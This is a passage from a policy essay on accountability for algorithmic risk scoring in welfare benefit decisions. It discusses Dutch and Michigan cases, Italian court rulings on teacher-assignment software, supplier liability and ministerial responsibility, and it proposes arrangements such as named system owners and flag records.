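A reviewer who sees a score but not the data behind it is in a similar position. So far, though, reviewers have seldom taken the blame in benefit cases. No Dutch forum judged them individually, and the longest-lasting claims in Michigan were against senior officials and companies. Elish writes about accidents, after which journalists look for the person at the controls, but nobody looks for such a person when a benefit arrives two months late. A law that makes one person solely responsible in advance could change that.

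Reviewers should answer for what they could see and do. A reviewer who rejects a claim without reading the childcare contract in the file is responsible for that mistake, but cannot answer for an indicator that the agency kept hidden. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) points out that the human often comes in only at the end, after others have settled the system's objectives and data. Santoro calls it an "oversight fallacy" to hold people accountable for the visible outcomes but not for those earlier choices.

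### The agency

The agency made those earlier choices, or at least approved them. It also has the legal power to grant, delay or refuse the payment. Unlike the citizen, it can order an analyst to open the scorecard and a reviewer to release the money.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, explained what follows from this power in two cases about teachers. Italy still had no statute on algorithmic decisions by public bodies (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023), so the court relied mainly on general principles of administrative law and European privacy law.

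In 2015 Italy's education ministry recruited teachers under a special national plan and let a program assign them to schools. Some experienced teachers were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, or to a type of school where they had never worked. A few weeks later, lower-ranked teachers got the posts that these teachers had wanted. Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 8 aprile 2019, n. 2270* (2019) treated the program itself as an administrative act, which had to meet the usual legal standards. The ministry had to disclose who wrote the program, how they developed it, what priorities it applied and which data it used. It also had to translate the formula into a rule that citizens and judges could read. Judges had to be able to check the whole process, including how staff entered the data.

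The second case, Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), was about transfers. The ministry argued that the algorithm merely put its instructions into mathematical form, and the court replied that the ministry had to prove this. The court set two minimum conditions for using an algorithm in a public decision. The method and criteria must be fully knowable, and the decision must be attributable to the authority with the legal power to make it, which must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful. Software companies cannot plead secrecy, because they accept the transparency required of public power when they supply a product for its use.

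In the first case, the outcome also appeared to break the rules on teachers' preferences. In the second, the court held that being unable to understand how the program had filled the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure, so a teacher did not have to find the error in a program she could not see.

These rulings do not fit a flagged parent's case perfectly, because the Italian program assigned the posts, whereas a risk score usually only selects a file for review. An agency could argue that the reviewer's decision is the administrative act and that the score is only preparation, and the two rulings do not settle that question.

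Making an agency liable may also leave its staff with little reason to take care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. If the treasury pays the damages, even the agency's managers may not notice the cost.

But an agency that compensates a citizen can still discipline or retrain the employee who made the mistake. The agency can also identify that employee much more easily than she can, so suing the agency spares her from having to find out who was at fault.

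Making departments pay compensation from their own budgets can also give managers a reason to take care. Suppose a department could prevent 100 wrongful delays a year by spending €30,000 on checking its data, and each delay costs €500 in compensation. If the treasury pays the compensation, the department saves €30,000 by skipping the checks. If the department pays, skipping the checks still saves €30,000 but costs it €50,000 in compensation. However, the manager then also has a reason to dispute claims and hide mistakes, so somebody outside the department should decide who gets compensation.

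### Suppliers and data sources

An agency often depends on other organisations to explain a flag. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe systems in which several organisations each control a part and exchange data. Even a home thermostat can be part of such a system if it uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers owned by others.

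Cobbe and colleagues argue that much modern software is no longer built or assembled by a single organisation, the case that discussions of many hands have usually focused on. The supplier may keep the model on its own computers, so the customer sends data and gets back only a result. Suppliers and data flows also change constantly, so the version that produced a score in March may no longer exist when the citizen complains in June. Each organisation knows little about who else is involved beyond its "accountability horizon", which is sometimes only one or two steps away. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that few studies have documented which organisations depend on which, so researchers do not know much more.

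*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. In the case of the parent whose childcare centre had moved, the keeper of the register held the wrong address and could correct it, but may not have known that anybody used the address to calculate a risk score. The Benefits service chose distance as an indicator and knew that a high score would delay her money. It could also have asked her to confirm the address.

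The keeper of the register should correct the address there, because if the service corrects only its own copy, the next update may bring the old address back. European privacy law also requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But the service should ask the keeper for the correction, rather than leave the parent to find the keeper herself, because the service used the address against her. Until the address is corrected, the service should leave the distance out of her score.

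If the software is at fault, the citizen's simplest route is to claim from the agency, which can then try to recover the money from the supplier. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. The suits against Michigan's suppliers ended without a verdict on liability, so an agency would do better to set out the supplier's liability in the contract.

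The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Santoro wants suppliers to show at that point how their systems stay within the limits the authority has set. An agency could also demand access to the method, a deadline for repairs and a contribution to any compensation. Suppliers would charge more for accepting these risks, and small companies might not bid.

### The minister

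Under ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to parliament for what the ministry's officials do, even when the minister didn't know about it. Parliament can hardly question thousands of officials, so it questions the person who can give them orders. The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless disclosure would harm the interests of the state. By convention, a minister who loses parliament's confidence resigns.

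In 1954 the British home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told parliament that ministers need not defend officials' wrongful conduct if they neither knew of it nor approved it. On this view, ministers still had to explain to parliament what had gone wrong, even if their ignorance might excuse them from blame.

Ministerial responsibility depends on officials telling the minister the truth. They decide what goes into the minister's briefings, and may leave out mistakes they could be blamed for. The minister can then mislead parliament in good faith, and parliament will judge the minister on the wrong facts. Ministers resigned over the Dutch benefits scandal, but parliament was still discovering missing documents years later.

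A minister can stop a model, fund more reviewers or propose a change in the law, but cannot explain why a particular parent scored 0.87. The minister's resignation would not correct that parent's record either.

Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as choosing poor data, from political ones, such as failing to decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. This suggests that the head of the agency should answer for administrative errors, such as a wrong address that nobody corrected, and the minister for political choices, such as using nationality as an indicator or withholding money during a check. The minister should have to approve such choices in writing beforehand. A minister who signed could not later claim not to have known, although one who had to sign dozens of approvals might not read them all.

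### Whether learning machines create a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what to expect. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

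A learning machine can change its own rules while people are using it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. He argues that society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

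Matthias's argument does not fit most of the systems that have flagged citizens. The Dutch childcare model used a scorecard that stayed fixed between training rounds, and Michigan's program followed rules that people had written. Matthias also rules out having an expert check every result because he has in mind machines for places without experts, such as a cancer test for remote areas, but benefits agencies employ reviewers. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without proper warnings. Similarly, an agency can be responsible for choosing a model whose results it cannot predict or explain.

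Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions several, including Tigard, who argues that no gap remains once we are clear about the concepts. List suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. That would not help a flagged parent, because a risk model has no money to compensate her and parliament cannot question it.

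Administrative law offers a more practical answer because it names the responsible authority in advance, so the parent does not have to show that anybody could have predicted her score. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that agencies that use AI still have a duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. If this is right, the parent already knows who is responsible, but she lacks an explanation and a way to enforce her right to one.

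This reply is convincing about legal responsibility, but it does not settle who deserves blame or who will try to prevent the next mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat these as separate problems, and note that a bureaucracy can have them without any learning software. An analyst may pick an indicator without feeling responsible for its effects, even though the law holds the agency responsible. *Find the Gap* argues that people who work with autonomous systems rarely have roles that require them to answer to the people those systems may harm. An agency could change this by having its analysts help answer complaints about the model.

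### Four arrangements and what they cost

An authority can take several steps to make its flags easier to explain and its mistakes easier to correct. Some public bodies have tried or planned parts of these steps.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each system | The owner may become a scapegoat | Rotterdam's plan for a replacement welfare model, which it abandoned |
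| A record of the data behind each flag | Another store of sensitive data | Amsterdam's Smart Check, which showed staff the data behind a flag |
| A single contact who must trace and correct errors | Staff time | Counsellors in the Dutch guidance programme, who correct wrong details with parents |
| No disadvantage from an unexplained flag | Some wrong payments go out | The Italian rulings of 2019 |

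When a model has a named owner, parliament, auditors and the agency's own staff know whom to question about it. The owner needs the power to stop the system and a budget to repair it. Otherwise, the agency has only shifted the blame from the reviewer to a manager who also has little control over the system. Owners change jobs, so a successor should have to review the open complaints and formally take over the system.

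The record preserves the facts people need to check a flag. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal for "reviewability", which means recording suitable information at every stage of the decision process, including what the people involved did. For a single flag, one page might be enough to list the model version, the threshold, and each fact with its source, date and effect on the score. The parent's page would have shown the 38 kilometres and the day the service copied the old address.

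A record also makes it harder for an agency to invent reasons afterwards. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the reasons given for official decisions now that chatbots can simulate reasoning. An agency could use a chatbot to write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its score. A judge could check that explanation against the record.

Records of who was once flagged can turn into a list of suspects, as the Dutch fraud register showed. The agency should keep these records away from fraud investigators and delete them when the citizen can no longer appeal.

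The third arrangement would spare citizens from ringing one office after another, as people in Michigan had to. A proper contact would have to stay with the case until the source had corrected the error and the agency had recalculated the score. The Dutch counsellors come close, but they help only parents who are likely to owe money, and their colleagues in fraud control can read their notes.

The staff time needed depends mainly on the number of flags. If one flagged person in ten asks for help and each case takes six hours, an agency with 1,200 flags a year would need 720 hours, a little under half a full-time job. For Michigan's 40,195 automatic fraud findings, the same assumptions give about 24,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work. That is a lot of staff time, but Michigan later had to review all those findings anyway.

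The rule on unexplained flags would help citizens most, because it would give authorities a strong reason to pay for the other three. The agency could still check a flagged file, but it could not delay the citizen's payment or treat the flag as evidence against her unless it could explain the flag in terms she could test. It would also have to show that the explanation was true, because otherwise it could satisfy the rule with a standard sentence.

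The Italian rulings are a partial remedy because they invalidated a procedure that nobody could explain. But they came after the harm, and only for teachers who went to court. A general rule would have to apply as soon as a citizen is flagged.

The rule would cost money. For example, an agency might be unable to explain its flags on 100 new applications, each for €900 a month, and need two months to check them. If it pays during the check and 30 applicants turn out to be ineligible, it will have wrongly paid out €54,000. If it withholds the money instead, the other 70 will have to wait for €126,000 they are entitled to. The agency could still stop payments when it has specific evidence of fraud, such as a forged contract, because it could then say what the evidence is.

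The agency would also have to be careful about reclaiming wrong payments. In the Dutch scandal, the debts did more harm than the delays. If an applicant made an honest mistake, the agency should let her repay in affordable instalments and write off at least the part it paid because its own check took too long.
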